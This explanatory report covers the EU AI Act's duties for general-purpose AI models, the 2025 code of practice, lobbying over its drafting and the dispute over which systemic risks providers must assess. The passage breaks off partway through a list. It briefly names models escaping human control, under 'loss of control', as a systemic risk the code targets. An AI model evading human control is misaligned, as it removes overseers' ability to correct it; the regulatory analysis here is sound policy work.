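# Civil society, the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the designation of systemic-risk models

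## What the AI Act asks of general-purpose AI models, and what the code is for

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it governs AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. Chapter V governs general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many products. Examples include the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. The scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that these duties apply wherever the provider is based, so a laboratory in California has the same duties as one in Paris.

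Chapter V of the AI Act is short by design. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, the Act sets the results that providers must achieve and leaves the technical solutions to standards and codes of practice. For example, providers of very capable models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, but the Act does not prescribe the tests or the level of risk at which a release should stop. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 ("the code") fills in much of that detail. Its wording therefore determines much of what the law means in practice, which is why civil society groups spent so much effort on it even though signing is voluntary.

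### Two tiers of duty

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model owes the duties in Article 53. The European Commission's *Article 53*, part of its online edition of the Act as amended to July 2026, lists four:

- The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results. It hands this over on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers.
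- It must give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act.
- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the policy has to find and respect the notices by which authors and publishers opt out of text and data mining.
- It must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

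Providers must publish only the last of these. Those that release a model's weights and key information under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

Article 55 adds a second tier of duties for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) summarises them. Providers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it fail or misbehave), and assess and mitigate possible systemic risks. They must also track, report and address serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

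The upper tier's rules also cover more of a company's own use of its models. Ordinarily, a provider that builds a model into its own product has placed that model on the market. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This exception does not apply to systemic-risk models.

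"Systemic risk" has a particular meaning here, and much of the later argument turns on it. The definition, Article 3(65), appears in full in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, on a reference site that this AI safety non-profit runs. It has three parts:

1. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
2. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
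3. It must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, that is, from the model into the many products that other companies build on it.

High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models (Article 3(64)), so the standard rises as the best models improve.

The second part of the definition is broad and explicitly names fundamental rights, but the first part covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. A model that produces discriminatory text may harm people's rights, but small and old models produce such text too, so one can argue that the risk is not specific to those capabilities. The Commission's examples in *Scope and objectives* are more dramatic: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, models that escape human control, and the strategic distortion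 of people's behaviour or beliefs.

A model enters the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The European Commission's *Article 51* also allows the Commission to place a particular model in this tier by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

### What the code can do in law

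The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters cover the Article 53 duties and are open to every provider. The safety and security chapter covers the Article 55 duties, so it is relevant only to the few companies with systemic-risk models.

Following the code does not give a provider a "presumption of conformity", although commentators often write that it does. The difference affects how much protection a provider gets from signing. Under EU product law, a presumption of conformity means that a company following the relevant standard counts as compliant with the duties the standard covers unless the authority proves otherwise. Article 53(4) reserves this presumption for European harmonised standards, which the EU's official standards bodies write at the Commission's request. It provides only that providers "may rely on" codes to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised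 standard is published. Article 55(2), as reprinted in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, makes the same distinction for systemic-risk models. The EU removed any remaining doubt when it amended the Act in July 2026. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that the codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

Signatories therefore have a recognised way to argue that they comply, but the Commission can still find that they do not. A provider that neither adheres to the code nor follows a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. A standard is unlikely to replace the code soon. A July 2026 briefing by the law firm Akin, on Mondaq, reports the first European standard supporting the Act, with more to come by early 2027, but the standards it describes support the rules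 on high-risk AI systems.

The code matters more in practice than its legal status suggests. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) says that enforcement would focus on monitoring signatories' adherence to the code. If the AI Office keeps to that, it will probably not start by checking risks or disclosures that the drafters left out, even where the Act is broad enough to cover them.

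Before providers could rely on the code, the original Act required the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, to assess whether it covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and to publish the result. The Commission and the Board have since confirmed that the code is an adequate voluntary tool. Under the old Article 56(6), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission could go further and give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by approving it through an implementing act, a binding measure that the Commission adopts under the supervision of member states.

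That option no longer exists. The 2026 amendment deleted it, on the reasoning that a code with so little legal effect does not need formal approval. Under the new wording, the Commission makes the adequacy assessment itself, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes it. The edit left a loose end. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure has gone. Recital 41 supplies the intended reading, which is that providers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. (The recital cites Article 54(2) where it apparently means 55(2).)

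*Article 56* also allows the Commission to impose common rules by implementing act if no code was finished by 2 August 2025, or if the assessment finds the code inadequate. During the drafting, this gave companies a reason to prefer a code they found acceptable to mandatory rules.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* commits the AI Office to reviewing the code at least every two years, which suggests a first review by mid-2027. Existing signatories would then have to decide whether to sign the revised version, and they may withdraw at any time.

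### Who has signed

The Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). The latest list, in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), has 21 companies that signed the whole code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller European developers such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

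Meta has not signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI. In 2026 it signed a different code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, and the European Commission lists it among that code's signatories. A report that "Meta has signed the EU's AI code" may therefore refer to the labelling code, which does not concern systemic risk. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the general-purpose code's list of signatories either, but the Act still applies to all three companies.

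The list of full signatories has shrunk since its peak. An earlier copy of the European Commission's page listed 28; eight of those names no longer appear, and one, AI Studio Delta, has been added. The Commission gives no reason on the page. The eight include Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing. None of the eight develops frontier models, so their departure changes little for the safety and security chapter.

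According to *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026), the AI Office also chairs a task force of signatories on how to apply the code. The task force first met at the end of January 2026, and its work covers guidance, technical developments and research.

### The main dates, and what the 2026 amendments changed

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
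| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline for the code, which the drafters miss |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the code |
| 2 August 2025 | Articles 53 and 55 begin to apply |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws |
| 27 July 2026 | The AI part of the Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
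| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |

For a full year, providers had duties that nobody could enforce. The Commission has been able to investigate them, order corrections and impose fines only since August 2026, as Soares (2026) describes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

The delay to the AI Act that made headlines applies to its rules on high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools. The Omnibus, which the Commission put forward as simplification, postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the Omnibus does not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. The enacting text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not change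 Articles 51 to 55, so the two tiers, the compute threshold and the Commission's power to designate models remain as they were in 2024.

The changes that do affect model providers are peripheral to Chapter V. Besides the new wording on codes, the Omnibus makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from the same corporate group. OpenAI, for instance, will mostly answer to one authority for both ChatGPT and the model inside it. The Omnibus also requires the AI Office to have "adequate resources", subject to the EU budget. Companies whose generative systems were already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to make AI-generated output detectable. From the same date, the Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Child-protection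 groups sought this ban, but it applies to systems and does not add to model providers' commitments under the code.

### Who speaks for the public interest

Four kinds of organisation appear throughout the dispute over the code. They are allies on some points, but each focuses on a different part of the law.

Rights and child-protection groups include the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, the Brussels office of the Center for Democracy & Technology, and the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online. Because the definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, they argue that every provider of a systemic-risk model should have to assess dangers such as discrimination, loss of privacy and harm to children.

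AI safety organisations are more concerned with catastrophes from biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. They want rigorous testing before release, outside evaluators, and a regulator with the expertise to challenge a company's conclusions. They include The Future Society, the Future of Life Institute, the think tank Pour Demain, and SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management. Some of their work is explanatory, such as *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (Farrell and Emborg, 2024), a public guide written by people at Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute.

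Lobbying watchdogs, chiefly Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, focus more on procedure than on risk. They track which companies meet which officials, and they want public-interest groups to have the same access to the drafters as the companies the code is supposed to bind have.

Authors' groups such as the European Writers' Council care most about Article 53. They want AI companies to respect opt-outs, publish training summaries detailed enough for writers to tell whether a model was trained on their books, and pay for using those books.

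A small regulator has to divide its time among these aims. Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks. These priorities make sense if the main danger is a catastrophe. They would do much less for a novelist complaining about a mid-sized model's training data, or for a rights group worried about an ordinary model in very wide use.

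## How the code was drafted and who had access to it

Rights groups, AI safety organisations and authors' groups took part in drafting the code, as did the companies that would later decide whether to sign it. They took part on different terms, which the AI Office set out before drafting began.

### The rules of participation

The idea of a code came late in the making of the AI Act. In November 2023, when the law was close to agreement, the French, German and Italian governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the underlying models. The EU institutions then added codes of practice to the text during their closed final negotiations.

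On 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, the AI Office invited applications to take part. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest to Participate in the Drawing-Up* was open to model providers, companies that build on their models, civil society organisations, rightsholders, academics and other experts. Organisations had to be on the EU's register of lobbyists, and model providers had to show that they operated in the EU or planned to. Everyone admitted joined an online "plenary" with four working groups:

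1. transparency and copyright
2. identifying and assessing systemic risks
3. technical measures to reduce those risks
4. companies' internal risk management and governance

The work of the last three groups became the safety and security chapter.

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent, unpaid experts as chairs and vice-chairs of the groups. Their job was to read the submissions, run the discussions and write the drafts. They did not need consensus, so they could adopt a rule that most participants opposed.

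Legal scholars call it co-regulation when the legislature sets the duties and leaves the detail to a process that includes the companies concerned. The code is an unusual case because outside experts wrote the text, companies chose whether to sign it, and the Commission and the member states judged whether it was adequate. By contrast, industry bodies write their own codes of conduct under the EU's data protection law, and standards organisations write harmonised standards by consensus.

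Because the work was split this way, it is hard to say who is responsible for a given clause. The chairs' job has ended, and the Commission can reply that it did not write the text. It gave a similar answer when an MEP complained that the code was laxer than the Act on energy records. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission said it could only judge the code as a whole.

The call gave model providers, as the "main addressees" of the code, the privilege of attending dedicated workshops with the chairs in each drafting round, in addition to the plenary. The AI Office promised to keep these discussions transparent, for instance by sending minutes to all plenary participants. The distinction had a legal basis in Article 56, which lets the AI Office invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society and others "may support the process".

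### From the first draft to the final text

Most of the dates in this table come from the March 2025 version of the European Commission's public page on the drafting, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| Stage | What every participant could do | What model providers could also do |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation, 30 July to 18 September 2024 | Send written answers (about 430 responses) | Nothing extra |
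| Kick-off, 30 September 2024 | Attend an online plenary of nearly 1,000 people | Meet the chairs on 23 October, before a draft existed |
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Attend working groups from 18 November; comment in writing by 28 November | Attend a further workshop |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Attend working groups in the week of 13 January; comment by 15 January | Attend workshops in the week of 20 January |
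| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Attend working groups in the week of 17 March; comment by 30 March | Attend a fourth round of workshops in the week of 24 March |
| Final text, 10 July 2025 | No further comment round on the timeline | See the text early, by one account |

The October workshop gave the companies a head start. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) lists the public consultation and the workshop with providers as the two bases for the first draft. Civil society groups had sent in written answers by then, but only the companies had met separately with the chairs to discuss the subject. In January and March, the companies' workshops came a week after the general working group meetings, so the companies could respond to what others had said.

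The pace was hard on both participants and chairs. Participants had four days to read the first draft before the working groups began. The chairs then had three weeks to review roughly 350 feedback forms and produce a second draft almost twice as long. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they cited the "short timeframe" and said they had concentrated on clarifications and essential details. That draft came out six days before Christmas, with comments due in mid-January.

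The number of general feedback forms fell to about 230 on the second draft and 160 on the third. Small organisations may have been running out of time and people, or some participants may have had less to add. The later rounds also used separate forms for individual working groups, so the totals are not strictly comparable.

With the third draft, the chairs announced plans to invite civil society organisations to an additional workshop (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). By then the providers were about to start their fourth round.

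### What the lobbying watchdogs found

On 30 April 2025, while the chairs were working on the final version, the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published a joint investigation, *Coded for Privileged Access*. It draws on interviews with participants, some of them anonymous, and on confidential lobby papers from Google, Microsoft and Meta.

The AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up almost half of those invited to the provider workshops. European developers such as Mistral AI were also invited. About 350 other organisations, including companies that do not develop models, had no access to these workshops.

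Participants described the general meetings as tightly controlled. They had to submit questions beforehand through Slido, an online polling tool, where other participants could vote on them. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular questions, though sources said it sometimes sidestepped controversial ones. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom of expression group, said there was no chat and participants could respond to speakers only with emojis. Some speaking slots were available, but the deadline to request one could pass before participants had received the document under discussion.

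Finding allies was difficult too. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards. Sources said that the promised minutes of the provider workshops never reached the other participants. Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third draft, but van der Geest said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

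In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber the developers, but this mattered less than it would have if the chairs had decided by vote or if everyone had had the same opportunity to talk to them.

The Commission rejected the findings. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that no one had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had "the same opportunity to engage in the process through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second statement is hard to reconcile with the Commission's call for participants, in which it promised providers a channel that others would not have. Regnier may have meant that the chairs could hold separate meetings with anyone who asked, but a group with one person following the whole process could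 make less use of such meetings than a company with a policy department.

The evidence of unequal access is therefore strong, and its central point, that there were separate workshops, comes from the AI Office's own documents. The details about Slido and the missing minutes depend on participants' accounts. These are specific, and some of the people quoted are named, but most had an interest in a stricter code. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) endorsed the investigation, but two of the Council's officers were interviewed for it, so the endorsement is not independent confirmation.

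### Whether access changed the text

It is harder to show that the companies changed the code. The watchdogs' best evidence is two lobby papers in which Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved from the mandatory risks to the optional ones. That change appeared in the third draft.

The copyright section moved in the same direction. Under the second draft, companies were to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets obtained from others. Under the third, they were only to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information about those datasets. The third draft also replaced a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright with "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output. The companies had objected that the due diligence measure would "reverse the burden of proof".

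The companies asked for particular changes and then got them, but it is less certain that they got them because they asked. Their papers went to member-state governments, and the investigation does not trace them from there to the chairs. The chairs also had a legal reason to shorten the list of mandatory risks, because the Act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to high-impact capabilities. They are not free to explain what persuaded them, because their confidentiality declarations bar them from discussing details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval.

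Company pressure probably played some part, since the requests were precise and several changes in a single draft favoured the companies. The lobby papers alone cannot show how large that part was, or whether the workshops mattered more than pressure through governments. The investigation also appeared ten weeks before the final code, so it only covers events up to the third draft.

In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged on 30 June that a few leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version during those last weeks. If so, those companies could object to particular sentences after everyone else had finished commenting. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, so both were in a position to hear about such meetings. But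 their article is an opinion piece that argues for a stronger code, and it names neither the companies nor a source for this claim.

### The complaint about the consultants

The AI Office also hired a consortium of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to support the drafting under an existing framework contract. In early June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained about the arrangement to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported their claim that the Commission had not answered follow-up questions about it.

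According to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025), the complaint alleged that both consultancies had a direct commercial interest in the rules. In 2023 Wavestone announced that it would help introduce Microsoft's generative AI assistant, Copilot, in French companies. It won a "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award in 2024, the year the drafting began. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. The Commission's tender documents ruled out conflicting interests that could harm performance of the contract. In a 2020 case, the Ombudsman had warned against giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned.

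How much this matters depends on what the consultants did. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants organised meetings, handled communications and collected questions. Sources also said the consultants reviewed or summarised participants' written comments. That is the sensitive task, because a summary can determine which arguments busy chairs notice. Nobody has presented an example of a slanted summary, though, and Wavestone would not say which tasks it had carried out.

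Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the two groups consulted, thought that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants and that ties to an industry do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. But he said the arrangement could still be politically problematic, and that it was important to know whether the consortium had declared its ties and whether the Commission had checked them.

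Eighteen months later, there is no public sign of a decision. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* describes three ongoing inquiries into AI in the EU administration that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, listed in spring 2026. They concern AI standards, the use of AI by experts who assess funding bids, and gaps between the Act and the code, but not the consultants. Anjinho may have closed the complaint without opening an inquiry, or dealt with it privately.

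### The pressure from the other side

Meta attacked the code earliest and most openly. In a confidential paper on the second draft, it wrote of "regulatory overreach" and a "significant threat to AI innovation in the EU". Its chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, after the final text was published. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

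A code has no authority to add to the duties in the law. The Act's copyright duty, for example, does not explicitly require providers to vet datasets bought from other companies. The drafters could reasonably see vetting as part of a serious copyright policy, but Google and Microsoft could also reasonably call it an extra duty.

The US government supported the companies. In late April 2025 the Commission confirmed that it had received a letter from the US Mission to the EU objecting to the code. According to press reports cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, the letter called the code excessively burdensome and pressed for a pause in implementing the AI Act. President Trump had already threatened tariffs on governments that taxed or fined American technology companies, so the Commission had to consider trade relations as well as the content of the code.

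European companies also wanted relief. In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, publicly called for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. The Commission refused and published the code a week later. In its announcement, it promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden". IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* connected that phrase to companies' complaints about the EU's digital rules.

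There is also a practical case for giving providers more access to the drafters. Providers know best how their models work and which tests are feasible, and only they can sign the code. One civil society representative told the investigators that without the companies' signatures the code would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources". Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain thought the process "could be seen as a compromise" in which the AI Office included civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave providers direct access to the chairs.

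Nemitz and Oueslati reply that treating signatures as the measure of success lets companies dilute the text by threatening not to sign. They also point out that the Commission did not need anyone's signature, because it could still give the code general validity at the time.

Later events give some support to both arguments. Meta did not sign, but Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did, so the code survived one large refusal. It might have failed if all four had refused, and the drafters could not have known that they wouldn't. The need for technical advice is a good reason for the provider workshops, but it does not explain why the minutes were not circulated or why civil society got its own workshop only in the last round.

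Civil society groups had less leverage. Reporters Without Borders withdrew in protest. Others stayed because they feared that the minimum requirements would fall further without them, although one participant worried that their presence let officials "rubber stamp" the result.

### Who interprets the code now

The wording of the code is fixed until its first review, but many of its measures are general, and their meaning depends on how the AI Office interprets them. The Office discusses its interpretations with the companies in the Signatory Taskforce. A group that cannot sign the code, such as a writers' association, has no seat of its own on the Taskforce. The Taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members are in a "Vademecum" on the European Commission's page about the code.

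The Taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, from a civil society project on digital policy, summarises the July discussion. The AI Office's public account, which followed on 3 August, covers three points of interpretation:

- **Monitoring after release.** Information on how people actually use a model, and how it behaves, can feed into the assessment of systemic risk and complement the tests done before release.
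- **Competitors' risks.** Some companies reserve the right to release a riskier model if a rival has already released a comparably unsafe one. The AI Office said that they may rely on such "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence and procedures.
- **Web crawlers.** Signatories must publish information about the programs they use to collect web pages, and about how these treat robots.txt, a file in which a website states what crawlers may copy. Rightsholders should be able to receive automatic notice of changes.

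These are the AI Office's explanations of the code, and a court could read the Act differently. They still matter because the same office decides what to investigate. The office was fairly strict on marginal risk, so a meeting without public-interest groups does not necessarily produce a weaker rule. But outsiders learn about the discussion from a summary more than two weeks later and cannot see which objections the companies raised.

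Civil society's formal place is in a different body, the AI Act Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the AI Board on the whole Act. Applications closed in September 2025, but the AI Office had still not announced the members by the following spring. On 29 April, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026) and other organisations and researchers protested in an open letter about the delay and the lack of information. The Forum did not meet until 19 June 2026, too late for the debate on the 2026 amendments to the Act and almost five months after the Taskforce began meeting.

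The Forum has 174 members, selected from more than 700 applications, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 members from organisations registered as non-profits, about a fifth of the total. Many of the remaining members come from universities. Lupa.cz's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu* also lists the large model providers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI among the members.

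Abel Dantas, who represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the Forum, described the first meeting in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*. Dantas reports that the AI Office sets the agenda and runs the meetings, and that members receive no funding for their work. A company can send a salaried employee supported by a team, while a small association has to find the time elsewhere. Dantas also objected that members had to nominate co-chairs before agreeing the rules of procedure.

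The Forum adopted those rules and elected two co-chairs at its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The co-chairs are Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, who represents the non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, who represents the commercial ones. Two days later, the Forum's leaders joined a discussion at the AI Board about how the Act's advisory bodies could work together, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

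The post gives a rights organisation two years in a visible position with access to the officials who apply the Act, but no direct say over the code. Under Article 67, the Forum prepares opinions when the Board or the Commission requests them, and it has to meet only twice a year. At the November meeting, the AI Office presented possible subjects for the Forum's advice, and members discussed AI companions and AI agents. The Forum must also publish an annual report on its activities, in which its non-commercial members might be able to record issues the AI Office has not asked them about.

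## Whether risks to rights and democracy must be assessed

Google and Microsoft took a side in the main dispute over the code's content when they asked governments to make assessing discrimination risks optional. Article 55 obliges providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks" but does not list them, so the drafters had to decide which ones every provider must assess. In its comments on the first draft, CDT Europe, the Brussels office of the Center for Democracy & Technology, said this choice mattered because providers will prioritise the listed risks even if the list is open-ended.

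The final code makes every signatory with a systemic-risk model assess four specified risks, which mostly concern security and human control of AI. Rights groups wanted the list to include discrimination, invasions of privacy and sexual images made without consent, but they did not get this. They won back a duty to consider fundamental rights when looking for further risks, which the third draft had made nearly optional.

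### The list, draft by draft

| Risk | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
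| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | No separate entry |
| Manipulation | Mandatory; names election interference | Mandatory; names election interference | Mandatory; does not name elections | Mandatory |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional appendix | Within the broad types to consider |
| Invasions of privacy | Optional | Second-tier list to consider | Optional appendix | Within the broad types to consider |
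| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Second-tier list to consider | Optional appendix | Within the broad types to consider |

The European Commission's first draft of the code listed six risks that signatories would treat as systemic, the last of which was discrimination. Signatories could add others, such as large-scale surveillance. The drafters had not decided how to handle child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, so they asked participants.

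The second draft cut the mandatory list to five by folding automated AI research into "loss of human oversight". It kept discrimination, with a fuller description. The European Commission's text gave as examples models in "high-stakes automated decision systems" that discriminate illegally against large numbers of people, and biased models that pass their bias on to many applications. It excluded deliberate misuse. The draft also created a second tier of risks that signatories would "commit to considering" when looking for additional systemic risks. This tier included privacy, both kinds of abusive sexual imagery, democratic processes and infrastructure failures. Critics objected even then that such a ranking had no basis in the Act.

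The third draft therefore moved only discrimination off the mandatory list. Privacy and abusive imagery had never been on it, although some critics suggested otherwise, and only the wording about them changed. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) put all of these risks into an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration". A provider had to select one of them only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of its model.

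The third draft also narrowed the mandatory item on manipulation. The second draft had mentioned democratic values and large-scale election interference. The third instead defined the risk as targeted distortion of people's behaviour that was likely to cause significant harm on a large scale, and put "risk to democratic processes" in the optional appendix. Some election interference would still have fit the new definition, but providers would have had to work that out for themselves.

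A risk's place on the list also affected the later steps. Under the second draft, a company had to define tiers, including one it would consider unacceptable, for every systemic risk it identified. The third draft required them only for the four mandatory risks because, the chairs explained, tiers might not suit the others. That is a fair technical point, since a dangerous level of hacking ability is easier to describe than a dangerous level of bias. But CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the tiers amount to a company's own red lines. Under the third draft, providers no longer had to set any for fundamental rights.

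### Why the chairs shortened the list

In their notes to the third draft, the chairs wrote that they had narrowed the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They added that some of the dropped risks were serious, but that other laws dealt with them better. They named the AI Act's own rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies.

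The legal argument rests on Article 3(65), which requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. If a small, old model already ranks job applicants unfairly by ethnicity, unfair ranking is not specific to the most advanced models, however much harm it does.

There is also a practical argument against requiring model providers to assess these risks. A provider often does not know how an employer will use its model, while the company that sells a hiring tool built on it knows the job, the applicants and the cut-off score. In the second draft, the chairs had already listed among their considerations whether providers could assess a risk at their own level.

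The chairs responsible for the chapter still held this reading when the text was final. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the final text, they called specificity the "core component" of the definition. They asked the Commission to state in its enforcement priorities that the systemic-risk duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They said they had written the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it.

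### The letters of March 2025

On 25 March 2025, two weeks after the third draft of the code came out, eight politicians who had negotiated the AI Act sent a letter of protest to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They included Brando Benifei, who had led for the Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had led for the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council. The other six had negotiated for the Parliament. The letter had support from the centre-right, the centre-left, the liberals and the Greens.

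The negotiators wrote that making assessment of these risks voluntary "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement", meaning the deal between Parliament and Council. Their main legal point was that the drafters had confused the question of which models belong in the systemic-risk class with the question of which risks their providers must assess. Under the Act, a model belongs in the class because of its capabilities, or its impact and reach. The negotiators said its provider must then assess any systemic risk the model may pose, including risks to fundamental rights and society as a whole. The DSA works the same way. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU comes under its strictest rules and must assess a broad set of risks, whether or not its size causes them.

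The negotiators also argued that a code cannot narrow what Parliament and Council agreed, because under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice only the legislature can decide the essential elements of a law. They asked Virkkunen to reject the code if necessary.

Civil society groups wrote to Virkkunen later that month. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) carried the names of the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19, CDT Europe, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and several others. They expected six consequences from the third draft:

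1. Providers would pick risks from a menu, where earlier drafts had asked them to investigate and discover risks.
2. Responsibility would move to the companies that build products on the models.
3. Independent evaluators would examine only the risks that the provider had itself identified.
4. Providers could refuse to give those companies information about risks they had not selected.
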